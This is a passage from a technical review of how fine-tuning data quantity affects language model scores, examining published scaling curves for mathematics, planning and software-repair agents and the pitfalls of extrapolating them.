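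Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested predictions in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. They trained Llama models on synthetic mathematics problems and fitted the law to error rates on MATH, a set of competition problems. The curves for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models closely predicted the error rates at 7.4 million examples, little more than double the 3.2 million from which they were extrapolated. A power law with a floor failed to predict the 3-billion-parameter model's error rate. The longer forecasts look much less reliable. At 4 trillion tokens, nearly 900 times the largest dataset, the curves predict 84.4% accuracy for the smaller model and 83.2% for the larger one. Small errors in the fitted floors are a likelier explanation than more data reversing the order of two such similar models.

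Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, replaced $D_l$ with a term calculated from the model's gradients and early training. Across 14 models and three datasets, their prediction errors were 0.017 to 0.036, compared with 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law. The practical gain was smaller, since using their law instead of the rectified law to rank models by eventual loss raised the correlation with the true results by only two or three percentage points.

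They also offer a theory of the bend, based on an upper bound on the loss with two power-law terms, one dominating at small sizes and the other at larger ones. But on logarithmic axes, a sum of falling power laws can only flatten as the dataset grows, for the same reason that the ordinary law can only flatten, and an upper bound doesn't determine the shape of the curve beneath it. The theory therefore doesn't seem to explain why a curve would start flat and then steepen.

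### Accept then Stop

Lin and colleagues wanted to choose which model to fine-tune without using much compute, but small runs can rank models wrongly. After 12,800 instruction examples, Cerebras-GPT-256M had a lower loss than LaMini-GPT-124M (2.90 against 3.42). After 1,638,400 examples, LaMini-GPT-124M had the lower loss (1.74 against 1.88).

Their procedure, "Accept then Stop", works downward from the largest affordable dataset:

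1. Fine-tune on the largest subset and record the loss, then halve the subset and repeat until there are three points.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the size.
3. Halve the subset again and measure how far the new loss lies from the line, in units of the typical scatter around it.
4. If the distance is five units or less, accept the point, refit the line and return to step 3. If it is more, treat the point as part of the pre-power phase, discard it and stop.
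5. Extend the line to the full dataset.

With an eighth of the full data, the correlation across models between predicted and true losses was 0.91 on instructions and 0.99 on both translation and headlines. With 1/512 of the data, it fell to 0.46 on instructions, 0.62 on translation and 0.91 on headlines. Even then, the procedure's average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.59 for fitting the whole rectified law to every small run, which requires estimating more parameters than a straight line does.

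The procedure fails when every available run is in the pre-power phase, because it accepts the first three points unconditionally. GPT-2's published translation losses are an example. With runs of up to 3,200 examples, the procedure accepts the points from 400 to 3,200 and predicts a loss of about 2.1 at 1,638,400 examples, where the measured loss was 0.93. With runs of up to 102,400 examples, it keeps only the three largest sizes and predicts 0.88. The test in step 4 gives some warning in the 3,200-example case, since it rejects the point at 200 examples, but it can't correct the slope.

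### Flat starts in image models

Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, studied the same problem with image models. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on very small datasets, typically one to five pictures per class, and predicted accuracy on much larger ones. Their piecewise power law bends up to a switching size $N$ and is straight afterwards:

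$$\log(\text{error})=\begin{cases}\theta_1+\theta_2\log n+\theta_3(\log n)^2, & n\le N\\[2pt] \theta_4+\theta_5\log n, & n>N.\end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures. The two pieces must have the same height and slope at $N$, which fixes $\theta_4$ and $\theta_5$ and leaves four free parameters.

$N$ is hard to estimate when all the available points lie before it. Jain and colleagues trained a random forest on complete curves from other datasets to predict it. The piecewise law usually beat the ordinary power law even when the estimate of $N$ was off by a factor of three. On 16 classification datasets, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 9.2 to 5.8 percentage points, or 37%. On ten object-detection datasets, it fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points, or 33%. The ordinary power law still did better on four of the classification datasets and one of the detection datasets.

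Both laws predicted more accurately when fitted to larger starting datasets. When Jain and colleagues fitted them to sizes up to half of each classification dataset, the average error was 1.4 points for the ordinary law and 0.8 for the piecewise law. These forecasts also extrapolated over a shorter range, so better measurements don't account for all of the drop in error.

Extrapolating the ordinary law from a small start produced errors in both directions. The target was the accuracy reached by training on 90% of the full dataset. The law's estimate of the pictures needed was about nine times the true number on Stanford Cars, a set of car pictures, and about a fifth of the true number on Oxford Pets. The piecewise law alone did worse on Stanford Cars, with an estimate more than 16 times the true number. Adding data in stages, with each stage limited by the uncertainty of the fit, reduced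 that estimate to about 1.2 times the true number.

Nobody seems to have built a similar predictor for language models, though the 90 curves that Lin and colleagues published would be a natural starting point. Without one, a developer can try several values of $N$ and keep the one that best predicts the result at the largest measured dataset size. Jain and colleagues found that this simpler method also beat the ordinary power law on average, though by less than the predictor did.

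### Steep starts

A model can't score well on most tests until it produces answers that the grader can read. It may learn this very quickly, sometimes within the first hundred examples, and the score then rises much faster than the underlying skill. Suppose that accuracy among usable answers grows by two points for each tenfold increase in data:

| Examples | Usable answers | Correct among usable | Score |
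|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 95% | 42% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 46% | 46% |

A log-linear fit to the first two scores predicts 60% at 1,000 examples and 80% at 10,000. The skill itself grew log-linearly throughout, but with a tenth of that slope.

*Learning to Learn from Context* provides a milder example from real training. It trained models to answer questions using long documents, on nested subsets of 100 to 9,625 samples. The paper's wording suggests, but doesn't state, that the score of 16.0 belongs to the 100-sample model. If so, a log-linear line through that score and the 20.2 at 1,000 samples predicts about 24.3 for the full pool, and the model scored 22.8. If the 16.0 belongs to the 300-sample model, the line is steeper and predicts about 28. The smaller miss of 1.5 points is weak evidence by itself because each score has a sampling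 error of about 0.9 points on the benchmark's 1,899 tasks.

Another comparison in the study supports the same conclusion. Most of its models were trained on answers written by Qwen3.8-2.4T, but some were trained on answers from GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.2 as the teacher, 3,000 samples raised the score from 13.7 to 19.2, and the full pool, more than three times as large, raised it only to 19.8.

Part of the early gain may come from the model learning to reason for longer. Before fine-tuning, it typically reasoned for about 3,000 tokens. After training on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers, it reasoned for about 7,600, close to that teacher's 7,850. Kimi-K3 scored higher than Qwen3.8-2.4T on the benchmark but reasoned for only about 3,800 tokens, and the model trained on its answers scored just 19.7. Longer reasoning seems to have helped, and a model might learn it from relatively few examples. The published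 lengths cover only models trained on the full pool, so they don't show how early the increase happened.

A plateau after a steep start can also mean that the data has run out of variety. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 to 900 examples to identify themes in interviews with parents of children with a heart condition. They had GPT-4o compare the results with a baseline. The fine-tuned model's win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples, and they concluded that about 300 were enough. But their training answers were paraphrases of only ten themes, so the gains may have levelled off because further paraphrases taught the model nothing new. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of what training on 900 different themes would have done.

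### Signs of a misleading start

A few checks help to show which error threatens a forecast:

| Check | Flat start | Steep start |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling over the last few sizes | growing | shrinking |
| Smallest fine-tuned model compared with the base model | barely better, or worse | much better |
| Share of usable answers | steady | still rising |
| Length and style of answers | steady | moving quickly towards the training answers |
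| Base model with a few worked examples in its prompt | still far from the target | close to the first fine-tuned models |

The gain per doubling of the data is the most direct check but also the noisiest, so it needs repeat runs. If the curve starts steeply, plotting accuracy among usable answers beside the full score helps. If only the full score climbs quickly, the forecast should leave out the dataset sizes at which the format was still improving.

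Flat starts tend to last longer on harder tasks and with weaker models. Lin and colleagues noticed that almost all of their models had entered the steady decline once the loss fell below 2.2, the value at which Du and colleagues saw abilities emerge in pre-training. But a loss below 2.2 doesn't guarantee a steady decline. On translation, OPT-6.7B had a loss of 1.99 after 200 examples, yet its loss fell by just 0.03 when the data grew sixteenfold and by 0.09 when it grew sixteenfold again. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so there is little reason to expect one threshold to work for every model.

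The number of sizes beyond the bend matters more than the total number. Fitting a line and seeing any scatter around it takes at least three successive doublings, and testing the prediction takes a fourth. On translation, GPT-2's loss fell by only 1% to 4% per doubling up to 3,200 examples, then by a fairly steady 12% to 14% from 12,800 to 409,600. Getting four sizes past the bend therefore required training on about 200,000 examples, even though the series began at 200.

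Four dataset sizes are enough to forecast a few doublings ahead, but not to find the level at which loss stops falling. GPT-2's loss fell by about 10% and then 9% in the last two doublings, which is why the line fitted to sizes up to 102,400 examples ended slightly below the measured loss. A developer who wants to forecast much further needs results from sizes at which the curve has begun to flatten again. If the largest run a developer can afford is still on the initial flat part of the curve, the developer has no sound basis for a numerical forecast.

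## Published curves for mathematics, coding and knowledge tasks

Four studies provide some of the fullest data curves outside agent work. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, which require linking two facts. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used long worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (Song, Zhou and colleagues) trained ten abilities together, including biology, history and code. *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (Li, Chen and Varakantham, 2024) trained models on planning puzzles.

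| Study | Models | Training examples | Measure | Claimed shape | What the points support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, 7B to 70B | 100 to 10,000 | accuracy | power law in accuracy, with larger models curving upward | a steady rise, with the bend in doubt |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 316 to 1.2 million | accuracy | continued gains, no formula | continued gains on harder tests, levelling off on easier ones |
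| Song and colleagues | Chinese-LLaMA, 7B to 33B | 1 to 1,000 per ability | accuracy, or preference for the right answer | log-linear, with a different slope for each ability | different shapes for different abilities |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 100 to 4,000 | share of problems solved | gains that shrink with data | shrinking gains mainly near 100%, and an S-curve in one domain |

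### A power law in accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues trained each model for three passes on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until a dataset ran out. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, supplied 7,500 examples, and the multihop dataset only 2,700. They fitted accuracy as

$$P=aD^{1/b}.$$

For models under 10 billion parameters, $b$ ranged from about 5 to 23, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about 1.15 at the lowest $b$ and 1.03 at the highest.

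The paper's text doesn't name the axes on which larger models curve upward, but the exponents imply a logarithmic data axis and a linear accuracy axis, because with exponents this small the curve bends upward only on those axes. The formula bends upward on them for models of every size, so the bend in the fitted curves is partly due to the choice of formula.

The published coefficients also give only weak support for a bend specific to larger models' curves. In four of six comparisons between a 70-billion-parameter model and the smallest model in its family, the larger model had the smaller exponent. A larger model can still gain more points per doubling of the data because it starts from a higher score. For example, at 1,000 mathematics examples, the fits give 4.7 points per doubling for Llama-3-8B and 5.5 for Llama-3-70B.

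These power laws would be hard to tell from log-linear curves. For the three small models on mathematics, the largest gap between the fitted power law and a log-linear curve through its values at 100 and 7,500 examples is one to three points. For Llama-3-8B on coding, the gap is about 0.2 points, while sampling error on the 164-problem test is nearly four points. The power laws must also fail eventually, because they rise above 100%. The Llama-3-70B mathematics curve does so at about 30,000 examples, only four times the size of the training set, and the Llama-3-8B curve at about 250,000.

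The training setup may have steepened the curves too. Raghavendra and colleagues used more examples per update as datasets grew, after finding that this number strongly affected results on small datasets. The 70-billion-parameter models used 16 examples per update, so three passes through 100 examples gave them only about 19 updates, compared with 150 for the small models on the same data. If the large models were undertrained on 100 examples, their curves started too low and look steeper as a result.

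Leakage is less likely to explain the rise because Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newly written test modelled on GSM8K. Data quality also mattered. On instruction following, each doubling of the data multiplied Llama-3-8B's score by 1.06 with a dataset close to the test and by 1.03 with a more general one.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples changed, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Most format errors disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, as did arithmetic errors in mathematics. At the smallest dataset sizes, the curves therefore show the kind of steep initial gains that come from learning a format.

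They also report that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics). Each $R^2$ is based on only four levels of training, so the difference is weak evidence, and the falling error counts are more persuasive.

They challenged a hypothesis from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. If so, a small set of fine-tuning examples should be enough. LIMA used 1,000 carefully chosen examples to train a chat model.

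Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either those 1,000 chat examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself:

| Test | 1,000 chat examples | 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% |

GPT-4o nevertheless judged the chat-trained model's GSM8K answers better 84.4% of the time and the task-trained model's better 0.24% of the time. A developer relying on those judgments would have chosen the model that was much worse at mathematics.

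This comparison shows that general chat examples are a poor substitute for task examples. The evidence that 1,000 task examples are too few comes instead from the fitted curve, which rises from about 47% at 1,000 examples to 62% at 7,500.

### The case for a few good examples

Two studies in 2025 extended the small-data view from chat to difficult reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model reached 50.2% when trained instead on the 114,000 examples in an early OpenThoughts release, and fell to 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, whose solutions are shorter.

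Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends less on the difficulty of the task than on what the model already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. As evidence, they report that Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, scored just 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples. But the newer model's pre-training differed in both quality and content, and better pre-training would also help a model that was learning new skills from the examples.

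The study has no data curve because it compares different datasets, not different amounts of the same dataset. It also selected its 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong models to remove the easier ones. The result shows how much selection can achieve, but not how much another 817 equally good examples would add.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training the same base model on the full pool brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000, but training it on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results. A proper data curve would run from the random 1,000 to the full pool, and it rises. The comparison with the selected examples is flat because careful selection had raised the score from 1,000 examples.

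Muennighoff and colleagues' results still favored a larger dataset. After training on 1,000 examples, their model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, or 56.7% with a method that makes it reason for longer. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. Different teacher models generated the two datasets, so dataset size may not explain the gap, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could close it.

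Comparisons between papers need care because the two studies report AIME 2024 scores of 16.5% and 26.7% for the same model before fine-tuning, a gap as large as many claimed effects of data. The number of passes through the data also matters, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset could beat a single pass through a larger one.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* shares the small-data view that fine-tuning mostly extracts abilities already present in the base model, but calls LIMA's hypothesis wrong because fine-tuning can change behaviour far beyond style, for example by teaching a model to reason at length. It cites the large early gains from OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset that kept improving results up to 14.3 million examples, as support for extraction. But any log-linear curve has its largest gains per example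 at the start, so large early gains alone don't favour extraction over learning.

### Continued gains in OpenThoughts

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose questions, filters and a teacher model, then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples. They traced its curve in steps of about 3.2 times, starting from 316 examples. Their published scores allow a comparison of the last stretch across tests:

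| Test | Before fine-tuning | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Points per doubling after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% | 5.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% | 3.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.0% | 86.8% | 93.5% | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 0.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 0.3 |

The gains are too large to support a general limit of about 1,000 examples, but they are uneven. Scores on MATH500 and AMC 2023 were close to their ceilings, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, did not improve with more data. Results at two dataset sizes can't determine the shape of a curve, and Guha and colleagues fitted no formula. Their full curves also had dips and jumps that retraining and retesting did not fully explain, so a small bend would be weak evidence of the underlying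 shape.

The data axis counts examples, and the dataset has 16 answers per question, so 1.2 million examples contain about 75,000 questions. If the 100,000-example set was chosen at random, it already included about three-quarters of those questions, and most of the examples added later were new answers to them. In a test at a fixed 31,600 science examples, using 16 answers per question instead of one made almost no difference to the average score. In the mathematics results of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, new problems helped more than new solutions.

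The project's successive releases show how a misleading upward bend can arise. Its 7-billion-parameter models scored 14.3%, 29.3% and 60.7% on AIME 2024 with 17,000, 114,000 and about a million examples. The gain per doubling of the data was 5.5 points between the first two releases and 10 points between the second and third. But each release also had better questions or solutions. The next release added only a fifth more examples and gained another 8.3 points, which must come much more from the recipe than from the amount of data.

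### Planning problems, including harder ones

Li and colleagues used Blocksworld, in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Logistics, in which it plans deliveries by truck and aeroplane. A program checked whether each plan worked. With randomly chosen training examples, the share of problems solved was:

| Model and domain | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
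| GPT-3.5-turbo, Blocksworld | 61.8% | 72.4% | 81.9% | 91.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Blocksworld | 43.9% | 54.2% | 67.6% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Logistics | 2.8% | 10.3% | 44.4% | 72.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Logistics | 0.4% | 1.9% | 11.9% | 53.0% | – |

They describe the gains as shrinking and conclude that further improvement needs exponentially more data. This is true of GPT-3.5-turbo on Blocksworld, but even a log-linear curve needs exponentially more data for equal gains. Llama-3-8B's gain per doubling on Blocksworld grew from 10 points to about 14, then fell to 6.5 as the score neared 100%. Measured in log-odds, its gain per doubling grew throughout. On Logistics, the same model followed an S-curve, and Llama-2-7B's gains were still growing at 1,000 examples.

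The results on harder problems depend even more on where the measurements fall. Li and colleagues trained models on four-block problems and tested them with three to six blocks:

| Blocks in test | GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 → 1,000 | Llama-3-8B, 100 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.0% → 98.0% | 57.0% → 85.0% |
| 4 | 61.8% → 91.9% | 43.9% → 91.3% |
| 5 | 36.4% → 65.8% | 19.6% → 46.4% |
| 6 | 15.4% → 34.0% | 3.6% → 15.0% |

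The paper reports Llama-3-8B's four-block score at 1,000 examples as 91.3% here and 86.3% in the longer series, so small differences should not be given much weight. Still, a developer who tested GPT-3.5-turbo only on three-block problems would think it had little left to learn, even though most of the scoring range is above its six-block score.

More four-block examples may be an inefficient way to reach that range. Llama-3-8B solved 58.6% of six-block problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 six-block examples, about four times its score on the same problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 four-block examples.

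Selecting the training examples flattened these curves, much as it did in the mathematics studies. When Li and colleagues chose varied Blocksworld problems instead of random ones, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 71.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 94.9% after 1,000. The tenfold increase added 23 points, compared with 30 for random problems, because the model already scored higher with 100 varied examples than with 100 random ones.

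### Different shapes for different abilities

Song and colleagues trained models on the same number of examples for each of ten abilities, going from 1 to 1,000 in roughly fourfold steps. Scores in biology, history and code kept rising. Creative writing scores levelled off, while ethics and role-play scores barely changed. An average over all ten abilities would not show these differences.

For code and other open-ended tasks, a model scored a point if it assigned the reference answer a higher probability than deliberately damaged versions, so the code curve doesn't measure whether the model can write a working program. Each ability had only 100 test questions, which gives a sampling error of up to five points. Song and colleagues summarised each ability's response to more data with a log-linear slope, but a slope fitted to a curve that levels off is little help in predicting scores beyond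 the data tested.

Later runs with newer models showed the same contrast. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 4,000 examples raised logical reasoning scores by 11 points for Qwen1.5-7B and 10 for Baichuan2-7B. Their scores on continuing a novel changed by only one point between 2,000 and 10,000 examples, falling for one model and rising for the other.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

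These differences may arise because fine-tuning sometimes draws out an ability the base model already has and sometimes teaches it something new. Drawing out a single ability should produce a quick rise and then a plateau, because the model only has to learn when to use it. Teaching many separate facts or skills should take more data, since each needs its own examples.

A simple calculation shows the possible shapes. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 facts, one example teaches one fact, and test questions cover the facts as often as training examples do. If fact $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the examples, the expected score after $D$ random examples is

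$$P(D)=\sum_i p_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^D\right].$$

| Assumption | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One existing ability, drawn out within 100 examples | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 equally common facts | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000 facts, with the $n$th being $1/n$ as common as the first | 36% | 59% | 82% | 98% |

Accuracy on a knowledge task follows an S-curve as fine-tuning data grows if all the facts tested are equally common in the data. When some facts are much rarer than others, accuracy instead rises nearly log-linearly until few facts are left to learn, because each tenfold increase in data adds another group of rarer facts.

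But the last two rows would be the same if each "fact" were an existing ability that needed one demonstration to draw it out. A long rise could therefore come from drawing out many abilities, and a plateau could come from teaching with data that has no new material left. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or drew out what it could already do.

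Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 news events that happened after its pre-training data ended. Its accuracy on multihop questions, which required combining an event with another fact, rose from 12% to 37%. A version first trained to answer multihop questions went from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning must have taught the model the events, but the benefit of the earlier multihop training could reflect either a new skill or better use of an old one.

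The planning results are harder to explain as a change of format. Li and colleagues examined failures from before fine-tuning and found incorrect plans, not badly formatted ones. Training on Blocksworld also left Logistics scores at or near zero, so it didn't draw out a general planning ability. It may have taught the rules of Blocksworld or drawn out skills useful only there.

In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), models were trained on 8,454 programs to identify which functions in a program call which others. The score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 9.5 to 65.1 out of 100, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 46.6 to 71.2. The paper attributes the larger gain to fixing bookkeeping errors and argues that this much data can't create a capacity for reasoning about code. It tested only one dataset size, so its results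 can't show whether more data would have raised the scores further. If the gains came mostly from learning bookkeeping conventions, a few hundred programs should have produced most of them.

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) found that models still failed on about 15% of their own training examples after the training loss had levelled off. It identifies missing background knowledge as one of five causes. Teaching a model can therefore also produce a plateau, if the base model lacks the background knowledge needed to learn the remaining examples.

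Yu and colleagues describe a similar split in their survey. Some studies found large reasoning gains from as few as ten examples, even with corrupted content, which suggests that fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already has. Others found that fine-tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, which suggests that it teaches new ones. Yu and colleagues warn that many conclusions about reasoning data remain correlational.

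A more decisive test would give the base model perhaps a hundred attempts at every question before fine-tuning, then plot accuracy against the amount of fine-tuning data separately for the questions it solved at least once and those it never solved. If fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already has, most of the gains should be on the questions it had already solved. A sustained rise on the others would be much better evidence that fine-tuning teaches new abilities, though a hundred failures can't prove that the base model lacked the ability.

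## Published curves for software and tool-using agents

Many of the published data curves for long tasks come from agents that repair software, and most of these curves use the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes the project's tests. With 500 tasks, the sampling error on a score is about two percentage points.

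Five studies have plotted scores on this test against the amount of fine-tuning. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the smallest training set, 491 successful trajectories, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained on up to 16,639 trajectories in *SWE-Dev*, and Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) on up to 8,209 in *Skywork-SWE*. *SWE-Master* plots scores for up to 60,000 samples. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted scores against training steps in *daVinci-Env* for their OpenSWE models, which learned from about 13,000 trajectories.

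| Study | Model | Largest size | Data axis | Start | End | Claimed shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (SWE-Gym) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | successful trajectories | 7.0% | 20.6% | steady rise, no saturation |
| Wang and colleagues (SWE-Dev) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16,639 | unchecked trajectories | 13.0% at 574 | 22.8% | linear in log data, and linear on log-log axes |
| Zeng and colleagues (Skywork-SWE) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8,209 | successful trajectories | 6.4% | 38.0% | log-linear, no saturation |
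| *SWE-Master* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60,000 | "samples" | 6.2% | 57.8% | logarithmic, levelling off after 48,000 |
| Fu and colleagues (OpenSWE) | Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | about 13,000 | training steps | – | 62.4% and 66.0% | log-linear, no saturation |

Apart from SWE-Dev's, the start scores belong to base models. The SWE-Dev base model solved 1.8% of the tasks.

### Claims of log-linear growth

Pan and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of their trajectories. Scores rose with more data, most clearly for the 32-billion-parameter model, but three dataset sizes cover only two doublings. Each score is uncertain by about two points, so the difference between the two gains is uncertain by about five points, and the underlying curve could bend noticeably in either direction. They report roughly log-linear gains from increasing the number of attempts per task, rather than the amount of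 training data, and having a second model pick the most promising attempt. Choosing among 8 attempts raised the score from 20.6% to 29.8%, and choosing among 16 raised it to 32.0%.

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the data size, which would make the trend log-linear, but also that it is nearly linear on log-log axes, which would make it a power law in accuracy and therefore steeper. The two scores they state for the 7-billion-parameter model are for data sizes 4.9 doublings apart. Between them, the score rises by an average of 2.0 points per doubling if the trend is log-linear, or by about 12% of its value per doubling if it is a power law. The two curves never differ by more than 0.7 points in that range, which is well within sampling error, so it would be hard to tell from the measurements which one fits better. With ten times as much data, the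 log-linear curve predicts 29.5% and the power law 33.5%. With a hundred times as much, the predictions are 36% and 49%.

The batch size also changed along the SWE-Dev curve, from 32 for datasets of up to 10,000 trajectories to 64 for larger ones. The larger datasets therefore got fewer updates per trajectory, which could have slightly flattened the end of the curve.

The slope for Skywork-SWE is hard to estimate from the start and end scores alone, because the base model has had no fine-tuning trajectories and zero has no position on a logarithmic axis. The gain per doubling would be 3.3 points if the log-linear curve reached the base score of 6.4% at 10 trajectories, 5.0 points if it did so at 100, and 10.4 points if it did so at 1,000. A forecaster would need the intermediate scores and their errors before using the claimed trend.

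OpenSWE's data axis has a different problem, which is that training steps may not measure the amount of distinct data. At 128 trajectories per update, one pass over the 13,000 trajectories takes about 100 updates. The full five passes take about 510, close to the final steps that Fu and colleagues cite, 484 and 544. If the points are checkpoints from one run, every improvement after about step 100 came from repeating the same trajectories. But Fu and colleagues also mention building subsets of various sizes, so steps may stand in for subset size. In that case, step 199, the earliest they cite, would correspond to about 5,000 trajectories.

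They fitted a line to each of four combinations of model and agent software. The correlations with the logarithm of training steps were 0.88, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.97. A curve that levels off can have a correlation of 0.87, so the three lowest values are weak evidence against saturation.

The claim that larger models benefit more from extra data has even less support. Fu and colleagues write that the 72-billion-parameter model's lead over the 32-billion-parameter one widens with training. In one agent program, the lead grew from 3.1 to 3.6 points, a difference of two or three tasks out of 500. In the other, it was 5.2 points at both step 199 and step 544.

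### A plateau near 50,000 samples

The levelling off in *SWE-Master* can look like a contradiction of Skywork-SWE's log-linear trend, but one S-curve can produce both. Take an invented agent that scores 6% before fine-tuning, has a ceiling of 62%, and makes half of its total gain by 5,000 trajectories:

| Trajectories | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.3% |
| 2,000 | 22.0% |
| 4,000 | 30.9% |
| 8,000 | 40.5% |
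| 48,000 | 56.7% |
| 60,000 | 57.7% |

A developer who stopped at 8,000 could correctly report no saturation, since the results up to that point have a correlation of 0.997 with a straight line. The only mistake would be to extend that line, which predicts 64% at 60,000 and keeps rising. Measurements from 48,000 to 60,000 alone show a gain of one point, which another developer could correctly report as a plateau.

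The real plateau is less certain than the invented one, because the fine-tuning data grew by only about a third of a doubling over its last stretch. A log-linear curve that gained 5 points per doubling would rise by 1.6 points over that stretch, which is less than the sampling error on the test.

It is also unclear whether the 60,000 samples are all different trajectories. *SWE-Master* lists 52,845 successful trajectories before filtering and 12,567 after it, and reports training for five passes. Five passes through 12,567 trajectories make 62,835, which is close to the reported total, so the axis may count repeats. If it does, 48,000 falls near the end of the fourth pass, and the plateau shows that a fifth pass adds little, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with 50,000 different trajectories. A "sample" might also be part of a trajectory, which would change the count again.

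The plateau also doesn't seem to be the limit of what the model can solve. When the fine-tuned model tried each task eight times and another model chose among the results, the score rose from 57.8% to 70.2%, so the fine-tuned model must have produced a correct fix for at least 70% of the tasks. Imitating more demonstrations may have stopped making those fixes more reliable, or the added demonstrations may have contained nothing new.

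### Why the curves cannot be joined

SWE-Gym, Skywork-SWE and *SWE-Master* all fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and tested it on the same 500 tasks. Their end scores form a steepening curve when plotted together, but the curve may not show the effect of data quantity alone. The score rises by 4.3 points per doubling from 491 to 8,209 trajectories, and by 6.9 from 8,209 to 60,000. If *SWE-Master* really used 12,567 different trajectories, the second figure becomes 32 points per doubling, which is hard to attribute to quantity.

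The studies differ in much besides quantity:

| Models | Teacher | Agent software and turn limit in testing | Trajectories kept | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands, 100 | successful | up to 5 |
| SWE-Dev | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenHands, 30 | finished, success unchecked | 4 for 7B, 8 for 32B |
| Skywork-SWE | o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and others | OpenHands, 100 | successful | 3 |
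| SWE-Master | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | R2E-Gym, 150 | successful, on tasks the teachers solved only sometimes | 5 |
| OpenSWE | GLM-4.7 | OpenHands or SWE-agent, 300 | successful, on tasks solved in one or two of four attempts | 5 |

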